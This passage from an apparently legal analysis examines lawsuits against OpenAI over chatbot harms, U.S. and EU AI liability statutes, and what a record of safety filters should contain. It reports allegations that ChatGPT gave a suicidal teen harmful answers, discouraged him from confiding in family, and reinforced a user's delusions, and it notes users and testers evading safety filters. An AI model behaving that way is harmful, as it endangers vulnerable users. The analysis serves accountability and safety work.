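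Another set of figures is hard to reconcile with the 377 flags. A *News Alert* (2025) about the amended complaint says that 17% of about 300 daily chats in April contained self-harm language. If "chats" means messages, that is about 350 a week, compared with just over 20 flags a week. Either the lawyers counted more loosely than the classifier did, or the classifier missed most of them. A high miss rate would weaken the argument that OpenAI knew of the danger but strengthen the argument that its filter was poor.

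Raine's parents make both arguments about the last picture he sent. They allege that OpenAI's classifier gave it a self-harm score of 0%, although the company had advertised accuracy of up to 99.8%. They add that months of earlier conversation made the picture's meaning clear. A filter that examined only the picture would not have had that context.

### How OpenAI reads the same log

OpenAI answered in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes its position that a "full reading of his chat history" shows ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death. The company says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told the chatbot he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. According to Carrier Management (2025), the filing also says he described asking people in his life for help and being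 ignored.

OpenAI also relies on its terms of use. The teenager needed a parent's permission to use ChatGPT, according to Gizmodo, and OpenAI says he broke other rules too. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports the company's claim that he disguised his intentions to get around its safety filters.

| In the conversations | His parents' account | OpenAI's account |
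|---|---|---|
| Referrals to help | ChatGPT gave them, then continued with harmful answers | ChatGPT gave more than 100 |
| Reasons he gave for his questions | ChatGPT had itself suggested an innocent reason | He deliberately evaded the safeguards |
| His age | ChatGPT's memory recorded that he was 16 | The terms required a parent's permission |
| His earlier suicidal thoughts | ChatGPT knew about them and should have responded differently | They began years before he used ChatGPT |
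| His family | ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his mother | He said that people had ignored his requests for help |

The total number of referrals shows little about whether the safeguards worked. A referral works as a safeguard if ChatGPT then refuses the request, but it is little better than no referral if the harmful answer follows. Jurors would have to see what ChatGPT wrote in reply to each dangerous message and what it wrote next. The referrals also came from the model, so they are evidence about its safety training, not about what OpenAI did with the flags from its separate moderation software.

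His history of suicidal thoughts helps OpenAI on causation, because it suggests that he might have died even if he had never used ChatGPT. But he told ChatGPT about it, which makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that it couldn't have recognised the danger. Relying on the terms of use has a similar weakness, because courts expect companies to guard against foreseeable misuse, and a teenager ignoring an age rule is easy to foresee, particularly if the product had stored his age.

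At first, outsiders could not check either account against the full conversations because OpenAI had filed the transcripts under seal. In a December 2025 update, OpenAI (2025) said that the family wanted to keep only a select portion sealed and that the company would follow the court's decision.

### An account that OpenAI closed and reopened

The Raines allege that nobody acted on the flags. In another San Francisco suit, filed in April, a woman using the name Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI acted on a flag and then reversed its decision (*Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation Complaint*, 2026). Her former boyfriend had come to believe that he had found a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were watching him. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged these delusions and wrote dozens of false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues.

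On 28 August 2025 OpenAI closed his account for activity it categorised as "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and OpenAI refused the same day, writing that it had carefully reviewed the account. The next day it apologised, saying it had closed the account incorrectly, and restored his access. Doe reported him to OpenAI in November and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", but she says she heard nothing more. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. The court found him incompetent to stand trial.

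Doe's first claim is negligent entrustment, which typically applies when someone lends a car to a driver they know to be dangerous. This theory suits her case because it concerns OpenAI's decision to give him access again, so she doesn't have to explain how the model or the classifier works.

Some of Doe's allegations rest on limited evidence. She doesn't have the man's chat logs and relies mainly on what he sent her, including his emails with OpenAI. She alleges that a member of the safety team reviewed the account and reopened it. OpenAI replied to his appeal that a team was reviewing the details, but its email restoring his access the next day doesn't identify who made the decision. She also alleges that the account contained conversations with violent titles when it was reviewed. Those titles come from a screenshot the man sent her about four weeks later, so the conversations may not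 have existed at the time of the review.

OpenAI could argue that the original flag was a false alarm, and that a flag for weapons gave no warning of stalking. It would still need to explain why it changed, overnight, a decision it had described as careful. Neither argument would apply to Doe's report in November, which named the man and described the harassment. A specific complaint from a victim is much stronger evidence of what a company knew than a classifier's score.

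### Whether a flag creates a duty to warn

The lawsuits over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, concern what a company must do after it closes an account. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people there. OpenAI said afterwards that it had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 for violent content. It said it had considered telling the police but decided not to because it had not seen signs of a credible and imminent plan. Victims' families allege that the company should have warned the authorities.

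The ban is evidence that OpenAI took the content seriously, but it also gives the families their strongest argument, because the company can't say it overlooked the account. OpenAI's reply depends on its threshold for calling the police. A lower threshold would have led to more reports about people who were angry, ill or writing fiction, and a police visit can do far more harm than a blocked message. To judge the threshold, a court would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI had closed and how many of those users went on to hurt someone.

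That question arises only if the company owed the victims a duty. Under American law, people generally have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. One exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient threatens. Like the victim in *Tarasoff*, Doe was an identifiable target, but a chatbot company isn't a therapist and has many millions of users. OpenAI denies that it owed such a duty in the Florida State University case.

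A guardrail might itself create a legal duty. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco in June, includes a claim of "negligent undertaking". Under this doctrine, someone who begins to protect another person must use reasonable care, even if they had no duty to begin. A plaintiff could argue that a company took on this duty when it began monitoring conversations for danger. But the plaintiff usually also has to show that the careless protection increased the risk or that somebody relied on it. A person who has never heard of the monitoring would struggle to prove reliance.

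### If a company can block song lyrics

Plaintiffs also need to identify a precaution the company could have taken, and a precaution it already uses is the easiest to prove feasible. The Raines pointed out in their original complaint that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. In the amended complaint, they add that ChatGPT refuses to supply the full text of a recent book and once refused to make Adam Raine a picture of a public figure.

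The parents also use OpenAI's description of its safeguards as evidence against it, though the same description helped the company in a separate copyright case. According to the Raine complaint, OpenAI explained at a June 2025 hearing in that case that its models learn to recognise when an answer could cause harm, and then stop instead of answering. Doe similarly alleges that OpenAI could have used the hard stops it applies to copyright to end conversations that showed paranoia and fixation on a real person.

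Copyright is much easier to filter than self-harm, because software can compare an answer with the text of a known book and get a definite result, while deciding whether someone is in danger takes judgment. A good copyright filter therefore doesn't prove that an equally accurate self-harm filter was available. But the Raines can also point to the alleged flags and argue that OpenAI already had software that detected the danger and software that stopped conversations, and chose not to connect the two.

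OpenAI can reply that ChatGPT shouldn't end a conversation with someone in distress. A user who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts may feel rejected, whereas one who is refused a song's lyrics loses very little. The company said in August 2025 that it trained ChatGPT to respond supportively to users who express suicidal thoughts and direct them to help. That is a reason not to refuse every conversation about suicide, but it doesn't justify giving a suicidal user dangerous information, which a model can withhold while continuing to talk.

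The Raines also cite a September 2025 open letter in which clinicians suggest a less drastic measure than ending the conversation. Under their proposal, ChatGPT would immediately tell any user who expressed suicidal thoughts that it isn't human and direct them to a trusted person or a crisis line. This would have been simple to build. But the letter came five months after Adam Raine's death, so by itself it doesn't prove that a careful company would have known to do this earlier.

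### Rules that became looser

The Raines argue that OpenAI removed a safeguard it already had. Their evidence is a series of published guidelines for ChatGPT's behaviour, which are instructions for the model rather than guardrails.

| Date | What the guidelines required, as the complaint quotes them |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm" |
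| 8 May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, provide crisis resources, and don't "change or quit the conversation" |
| 12 February 2025 | "Take extra care in risky situations" and "try to prevent imminent real-world harm"; the list of disallowed content no longer includes self-harm |

Dropping a rule can be more damaging to a company than never having had one. The old rule is evidence that the company had recognised the danger and that a stricter rule was feasible, so it is harder for the company to argue that it didn't think of the danger or couldn't find a workable precaution. The Raines allege that OpenAI made the changes to keep people using ChatGPT. They say that their son's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 in April.

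The documents are less one-sided than this account suggests. The 2022 rule covered requests for certain content, and the parents read it as a ban on any discussion of suicide. It would plainly have applied to some of the answers they complain about, but less clearly to a user who was only describing despair. The *News Alert* also says that the 2025 guidelines downgraded the ban on encouraging self-harm to an instruction to take care, but the complaint acknowledges that they still said ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm". If so, the answers the parents quote may have broken OpenAI's rules, and the failure would be in the model's training or in the filters around it.

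The rise in his use after February doesn't prove that the new wording caused it. A model doesn't necessarily change on the day a company publishes new guidelines, and a person may use a chatbot more because their condition is getting worse. Internal records of why OpenAI changed the rule would be better evidence. References to clinicians' advice would support the company's explanation, and references to the time users spend on ChatGPT would support the parents'.

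OpenAI's test results may also help the parents. They allege that the company moved up the launch of GPT-4o, the model their son used, to May 2024 to get ahead of Google, and cut months of planned safety testing to a week. In tests that used a single prompt, GPT-4o responded safely to every request for self-harm instructions. In August 2025, OpenAI published results from tests with several turns of conversation, in which the model responded safely to 73.5% of these requests. The newer test may also have been harder in other ways, so conversation length may not explain the whole difference. But OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and a perfect score on single prompts is weak evidence of care for a product designed for such conversations.

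In their complaint, the parents also criticise OpenAI's conduct after the death, including new parental controls that they call superficial. Rule 407 and its state equivalents limit the use of later improvements to prove negligence, but they don't exclude evidence of a decision to loosen a safeguard.

### Promises of safety

A company that advertises its safeguards may be liable for misleading people about them. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each brought claims of this kind against OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October 2026. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan attacks. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company of claiming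 that ChatGPT is safe while the chatbot coaches people to kill themselves.

*States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the states rely on consumer protection laws. Under such laws, a state can often win by proving that a company's statements were likely to mislead consumers. It usually doesn't have to prove that the statements caused a particular death, so it can avoid the argument over causation in Raine. The suits came soon after Meta agreed to pay $18 billion in a settlement over children's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

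OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter guardrails and parental controls. These features may help show that the company is careful now, but they don't prove that its earlier statements were true. The admission that no system is perfect helps OpenAI if it told users the same thing at the time. The exact wording of each promise also matters a lot, because courts often treat a general claim such as "industry-leading" as ordinary sales talk, but an expert can test a claim that a classifier is 99.8% accurate.

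Companies may also claim immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. In September 2026 a federal judge in California relied on it to dismiss a suit alleging that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe despite fraudulent cryptocurrency apps. The plaintiffs may amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The ruling shows that Section 230 can defeat a claim about a promise of safety as well as one about the content itself. But plaintiffs have a good argument that it doesn't apply to a chatbot like ChatGPT, because OpenAI's own model writes the answers, whereas the apps in Google's store were made by other companies.

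### Where the cases stand

The most important early ruling on these questions came in Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with the company's chatbots for months, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 the judge declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the First Amendment. She also let the negligence claims and the product claims over missing safeguards continue. Other plaintiffs can cite the decision to argue that such claims deserve a hearing, but the case settled in January 2026, before any jury had examined the company's safety records.

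In California, the main group of cases against OpenAI is Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431. The order of 3 February 2026 in Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) coordinated 12 suits, including Raine, and recommended that they be heard in San Francisco. OpenAI supported coordination, and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a coordination judge took over. During the pause, no party could file a motion to compel evidence or continue a challenge to the complaints, but the two sides still had to negotiate in good faith over existing requests for evidence.

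After the order, OpenAI said the plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court they intended to file new cases. By October, the company faced dozens of private suits. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families in San Francisco who were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

Coordination makes any decision about OpenAI's internal records more important, because one order could make them available in every coordinated case. The families all need much of the same material, such as records of how the moderation software worked and why the guidelines changed, and the lawyers who asked for coordination expected to examine terabytes of data. Each family would still have to prove what happened in its own relative's conversations. The eight states' suits are separate, so eight other courts may have to decide which of the same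 records OpenAI must disclose.

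## Which laws give documented safeguards a fixed effect?

In an ordinary negligence case, jurors can give a company's safety records as much or as little weight as they think right. Some statutes partly determine that weight in advance.

Suppose the online pharmacy has tested its chatbot's self-harm filter on thousands of messages, recorded the miss rate and explained its choice of threshold. The filter then misses one message, and the chatbot gives a suicidal customer a dangerous answer that leads to a serious injury. The legal benefit of these records to the pharmacy depends on where this happens and who sues.

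| Law | When it applies | Effect of a record of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act | Since 1 January 2026 | Can defeat a suit by the attorney general |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Replaced from 1 January 2027 | Would have raised a presumption of reasonable care in a suit by the attorney general |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | From 1 January 2027 | Some records are compulsory, but compliance is no defence under other laws |
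| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar to SB 53, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| California's AB 316 | Since January 2026 | None directly, but a company can't blame the system's autonomy |
| EU Directive 2024/2853 | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Care is no defence, but records affect whether a court finds a defect |

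### A defence in Texas

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* comes closest to a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it has taken listed steps. Among other things, the Act forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, violence or crime. The state's attorney general enforces it.

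A company is not liable if it discovers its violation through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred, through testing (including deliberate attempts to break the system), by following a state agency's guidelines, or through an internal review. The internal review counts only if the company substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, or with another recognised framework.

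Following NIST's guidance is therefore not a defence by itself. A company that complied with all of it could still be liable if it never discovered the violation. If its testers did find the problem, it could escape liability even without following any of the guidance.

The wording leaves the scope of the defence somewhat unclear. It requires the company to discover the violation but doesn't mention fixing it. "Feedback" could also include a letter from the attorney general, but that reading would excuse almost every defendant, so a court may well interpret the word more narrowly.

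Under a separate provision, the attorney general must give a company written notice and wait 60 days before suing. The company avoids the suit if, within that time, it cures the violation, documents how it did so and changes its internal policies to prevent another. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for each incurable one, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

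The Act also creates a rebuttable presumption: the court must presume that the company used reasonable care "as required under this chapter" unless the other side proves otherwise. This applies even if the company has no safeguards. The presumption seems to add little, because most of the Act's prohibitions for private companies depend on what the company intended, not on how careful it was.

The pharmacy has probably not violated the Act in the first place. Its tested filter is good evidence that the pharmacy meant to prevent self-harm rather than encourage it, and an accidental miss doesn't show otherwise. If someone complains through the attorney general's website, the attorney general can demand the system's performance metrics, known limitations and a description of its monitoring and safeguards, which a pharmacy with a good record could easily provide.

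The record doesn't give the pharmacy the same protection against its customer. The Act creates no private right to sue, so the customer would bring an ordinary negligence claim. The four-part defence wouldn't apply to that claim, because it covers only a defendant "in an action under this section", which means a suit by the attorney general. The clause ruling out private suits more naturally means that the Act doesn't create any new ones, though the pharmacy might argue that, read literally, it blocks other suits too, because it mentions violations of "any other law" as well as of the Act.

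### Colorado's abandoned presumption

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) tied its presumption of reasonable care to particular documents. The law required companies that developed or used "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect people from unlawful discrimination. High-risk systems were those that make or substantially influence decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care.

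The Act probably would not have covered the pharmacy's chatbot. It exempted systems that only answer questions or make recommendations in ordinary language, if they were subject to a use policy that prohibited discriminatory or harmful content. The exemption required a written policy but not a filter to enforce it.

A better example is a landlord whose software recommends which tenants to accept. A filter meant to catch any recommendation based on an applicant's disability misses one, and the applicant is refused a flat. To earn the presumption, the landlord would have needed a risk-management programme that was reasonable in light of NIST's framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. The landlord would also have needed an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial change to the system. The assessment had to include performance metrics, known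 limitations, and a description of monitoring and safeguards. The landlord had to keep these records for at least three years after last using the system.

If the landlord had done all this, a court would have presumed that it took reasonable care. The attorney general could still have rebutted the presumption, for example by showing that the filter missed half of such recommendations in the landlord's own tests and the landlord did nothing about it. In an ordinary negligence case the plaintiff already has to prove a lack of care, so the presumption may not have changed many results. Its main benefit would have been that companies knew in advance which documents they needed.

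The Act had a separate defence for companies that found and fixed their own violations. It was stricter than the Texas defence because the company had to cure the violation as well as discover it, and had to comply with a recognised risk framework however it made the discovery. A company that relied on NIST's framework also had to follow ISO/IEC 42001. The company had to prove that it met all these conditions.

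Both protections applied only when the attorney general sued. The Act expressly excluded them from every other claim, so the landlord could not have relied on the presumption if an applicant sued under existing discrimination law.

In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law from February to 30 June 2026. A federal lawsuit followed, and a court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The state's attorney general said there would be no enforcement that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026), unless a challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. Companies are unlikely ever to use the original law's presumption, because it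 applied only in suits by the attorney general, who didn't plan to bring any.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops both the duty of reasonable care and the presumption. Companies must instead tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them, explain unfavourable results and, where commercially reasonable, offer a review by a person. For three years, they must keep records that demonstrate compliance, which can include version numbers, change logs and documentation of changes made to reduce risks. Under two provisions, complying with this law is not a defence to breaking another one.

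Under the new law, the landlord's record of its filter is ordinary evidence if the applicant sues for discrimination. The software developer's description of intended uses does have a fixed effect, because the developer is liable for discrimination only to the extent that the landlord used the software in a way the developer intended, documented, advertised or agreed to by contract. A developer can therefore limit its liability by clearly documenting the uses it intends, whether or not it has documented any safeguards. The law also voids contract terms that would make either the developer or the landlord pay for the other's discrimination.

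### Frameworks that developers must publish and follow

California's SB 53 applies its strictest duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company identifies models that could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, how it reviews before release whether those safeguards are adequate, and how it uses outside assessors.

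Under SB 53, a large developer that breaches its own published safety framework violates the statute, whereas a breach of the pharmacy's internal manual is only evidence. But the statute doesn't set a maximum miss rate or require any particular filter, so the company largely decides how much it promises. Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were off on its feedback platforms, and whether a gap like that violates SB 53 would depend partly on what the company's framework covered.

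Under SB 53, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. The parents in the Raine case had to infer OpenAI's reasons for changing its guidelines by comparing successive versions. SB 53 would require a dated explanation, but only for changes to safeguards against catastrophic risks.

Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about their compliance with their frameworks, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If a developer claims that its filter resists attack and someone later defeats the filter, the developer can use test results from before the claim to show that it was reasonable at the time.

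Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general enforces penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Regulatory Oversight, 2025). Whistleblowers can sue if a company violates their rights (Latham & Watkins), but the statute doesn't give people injured by a model a right to sue. The incident reports are also exempt from public records requests, so an injured person would have to seek them from the developer through discovery.

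New York's RAISE Act allows only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's attorney general enforces the law, and the version that the legislature passed in 2025 stated that it created no private right to sue. Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires independent audits. Large developers must have one every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A favourable audit would be more persuasive in court than a company's own account of its safeguards, and a critical one could be among a plaintiff's best evidence.

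The pharmacy is too small for any of these laws to apply. Even if the chatbot belonged to one of the largest developers, a single injury would fall far short of SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, which requires a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The miss would not violate the statute, and the record would not protect the developer from the customer's negligence claim.

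If a miss contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would have to report it, but could avoid penalties by showing that it had followed its framework and told the truth about it. Victims could still sue for negligence. Their lawyers would compare what the developer did with what it had published, and might argue that breaking the framework was itself negligent.

### Blaming the system's autonomy

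California's AB 316 bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the alleged harm autonomously. In the pharmacy's case, neither the pharmacy nor the company that built the model can escape liability by arguing that the model produced the dangerous answer on its own.

Under AB 316, the customer still has to prove negligence or a defect to hold either company liable, and the companies can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. They can't argue in defence that the model caused the harm on its own, but they can argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm because no reasonable test would have revealed that the model might cause it. These arguments may be hard to separate, because an expert might support both with the same facts about how models work.

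The argument about foreseeability is much stronger if the pharmacy can show which tests it ran. AB 316 gives the pharmacy's record no special legal status, but the law removes an argument a company could have made without any record.

### Liability without fault in the European Union

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Each member state has to put the directive into its own law. The old rules still govern products already on the market by 9 December 2026, but a software update that substantially modifies a product can bring it under the new ones. Chatbots change so often that many are likely to come under the new rules before long.

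Liability under the directive doesn't depend on fault. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, which includes medically recognised harm to mental health. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The pharmacy can't exclude this liability in its terms of service. If an attacker exploited a defect in the filter, the attacker's part in the harm doesn't reduce what the pharmacy owes the victim.

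A careful record therefore can't excuse a defective chatbot, but it can help show that the chatbot wasn't defective. One miss doesn't prove a defect, because people may not be entitled to expect a filter that never fails. The pharmacy could use its test results to show that the filter was as safe as the public could expect. This would be harder for a company that sells a guardrail as a separate product, because the directive requires courts to consider any failure to prevent damage when that is the product's purpose.

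Records also affect the burden of proof. Once the customer presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the pharmacy to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. If the pharmacy doesn't comply, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. It also presumes a defect if the chatbot failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

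Another presumption fits opaque models well. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the harm, even after disclosure, the customer only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the pharmacy has to rebut the presumption.

At this stage, the pharmacy can avoid the presumption for withholding evidence by handing over its logs and test reports, and it can use the same documents to rebut the other presumptions. A company that kept no records has nothing to hand over, and the lack of records makes the customer's case harder to prove, which may persuade a court to presume the defect.

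The directive also has a state-of-the-art defence, under which a company isn't liable if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The company's own knowledge and its competitors' practices don't matter. For products that stay under the company's control, such as a hosted chatbot, the defence also takes account of scientific and technical knowledge gained after release. Member states that meet the directive's conditions can remove the defence for certain products.

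The pharmacy's record would probably defeat this defence. If its test report gives a miss rate of 5%, the filter's tendency to miss messages was discoverable, because testing had already revealed it. The defence could apply only if the cause of this particular miss was unknown to science, and researchers have published a great deal about why filters fail. The same report could help the pharmacy against a negligence claim in California by showing that it measured the risk before deciding what to do about it.

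The directive may not cover every bad answer from a chatbot. Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, distinguish software from information, which is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice applied a similar distinction under the old directive in 2021. An Austrian newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours when it should have said minutes, and a reader was injured. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that its system's answers are also information. The customer would reply that the defect was in the software that should have stopped the answer. The surviving product claims in Garcia similarly concerned missing safety features rather than what the chatbot expressed.

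### Could federal law displace these statutes?

As of December 2026, no federal statute displaces the state laws described here. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at challenging and pre-empting state regulation of AI. An executive order directs federal agencies but can't repeal a state statute. Displacing one takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

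The order doesn't stop injured people from suing either. *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), a Bloomberg Government commentary by the attorney Lena Kempe, predicts that courts will keep hearing claims about the design of AI systems and advises companies to record their test results as "a crucial defense".

The federal government can also influence states through funding. The governor of Texas attached a statement when he signed the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) in June 2025, and it is included in the filed copy. He wrote that state agencies should do what is necessary to protect their federal funding if federal law prohibits states from enforcing AI rules.

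Members of Congress have drafted several bills that would go further than the order. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed pre-empting state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Later that month, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) described a measure on electricity costs as the only AI legislation that Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections.

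The effect on the pharmacy would depend on which state laws Congress displaced. If a federal law overrode only state AI statutes, Texas companies would lose their defence, and state law would no longer require large developers to follow their frameworks. Negligence and product liability law would still apply, and a jury would weigh the pharmacy's record like any other evidence. A federal duty of care could change much more, especially if it replaced state negligence law or defined which safeguards would satisfy that duty.

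## What must a record of safeguards show?

Unless one of the few statutes that prescribe documents applies, a company decides what to write down about its guardrails. A good record lets an outsider work out, years later, what the company knew on the day of the harm, what else it could have done, and why it didn't. An injured person's lawyers will also search the record for evidence that the company noticed a danger and ignored it.

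Suppose the online pharmacy's chatbot has 10,000 conversations a day, and the pharmacy keeps this record for its self-harm filter.

| Item | Entry | Question it answers in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Harm foreseen | A suicidal customer asks how much of a medicine is dangerous, and the chatbot answers. Staff found 20 customers asking this in 20,000 conversations from January 2026, which suggests about 10 a day. | Could the company have foreseen this harm? |
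| Rule and rejected alternatives | At a score of 0.40 or more, the filter replaces the reply with a crisis line's number and flags the chat. Rejected thresholds: 0.60 and 0.25. | Was there a better precaution, and what would it have cost? |
| Where it runs | Website and app, on the whole conversation, before the customer sees the reply. If the filter crashes, no reply goes out. It doesn't run on the staff test console. | Did the filter check this conversation? |
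| Tests | 16–20 February 2026, version 3: missed 20 of 500 risky conversations (4%) and blocked 100 of 10,000 harmless ones (1%). Two testers who tried to evade it succeeded after six hours. | How likely was a miss? |
| Remaining risk | On 27 February the chief pharmacist accepted about 0.4 misses a day. The decision expires on 31 August. | Who made this choice, and what did they know? |
| After a flag | The duty pharmacist reads the chat within 15 minutes and can take it over. About 110 flags a day take 3.7 hours. | What did the company know about this customer, and what did it do? |
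| Changes | 4 May: threshold lowered to 0.35 because of the miss on 21 April. Retest: 17 of 500 missed, 160 of 10,000 wrongly blocked. | Which rule applied on the day, and why? |
| Incidents | 21 April: a customer asked indirectly, over three messages, and the filter gave the chat 0.37. The chatbot stated a maximum dose. A pharmacist found the chat next morning in the daily sample of unflagged conversations and phoned the customer, who was unharmed. Pharmacists answered all dose questions from 22 April to 4 May. | Did the company know of this weakness before a later harm? |

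### What each entry is worth

If the pharmacy writes down the harm in advance, it can't later argue that nobody could have foreseen it. It loses little, because that argument would be weak for any company whose chatbot discusses medicines. A vague entry such as "harmful content" would help much less, since it doesn't identify the danger the filter has to address.

The rejected thresholds are directly relevant to breach. In the February test, a threshold of 0.60 would have missed 45 risky conversations and blocked 40 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.40 therefore catches about one more risky conversation every two days and blocks 60 more harmless ones a day, or 120 for each extra catch. Lowering it further to 0.25 would have cut the misses only from 20 to 15 while raising the false alarms from 100 to 400. That is 3,000 more harmless conversations blocked for each extra catch,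 though this estimate rests on only five test conversations.

Jurors may think that saving one life justifies interrupting 3,000 chats, so the record should also explain why the pharmacy disagreed. One good reason would be that a threshold of 0.25 produces about 410 flags a day. At two minutes each, these would take a pharmacist almost 14 hours, and customers in real danger would wait longer.

The entry on where the filter runs shows only where the pharmacy intended it to run. To show that the filter did run, the pharmacy also needs daily counts of the conversations the chatbot answered and of those the filter checked.

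Tests need a date and a version number because a result for version 2 proves little about version 3. The pharmacy should keep every run, including the bad ones, and state the uncertainty in its results. With 500 conversations, a measured miss rate of 4% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 2.5% to 6%. The pharmacy should also report results separately for ordinary customers and for people who try to evade the filter.

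A plaintiff's lawyer would most want to quote the line about remaining risk, because 0.4 misses a day is about 146 a year. But somebody chose the threshold, even if the record doesn't name them. From an entry such as "approved by the team", a reader can't tell who decided and may suspect that nobody looked at the figures.

The entries on flags, changes and incidents are persuasive only if they match what staff did. A 15-minute rule that staff usually break is worse than a one-hour rule they keep. Near misses belong in the record too. The customer on 21 April was unharmed, but the chat revealed a weakness that could have harmed a later customer.

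The date of writing also affects whether a jury sees the record. In federal court, a company that offers its own document to prove that the contents are true usually needs an exception to the rule against hearsay. One exception covers records that someone with knowledge made at about the time of the events, as a regular part of the business. A summary that the pharmacy wrote after receiving a lawyer's letter would probably not qualify. The plaintiff can offer the pharmacy's documents against it without this exception, so unfavourable pages get into evidence more easily than favourable ones.

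### Why "prevents" is a dangerous word

If the pharmacy's website claims that its filter "prevents dangerous advice", a single miss disproves the claim. The eight states suing OpenAI rely on laws against misleading consumers, and an absolute promise makes such a case easier. Vassilev, whose proof about prompts NIST publicised, likewise tells engineers that nobody can claim to be robust against all adversarial prompts.

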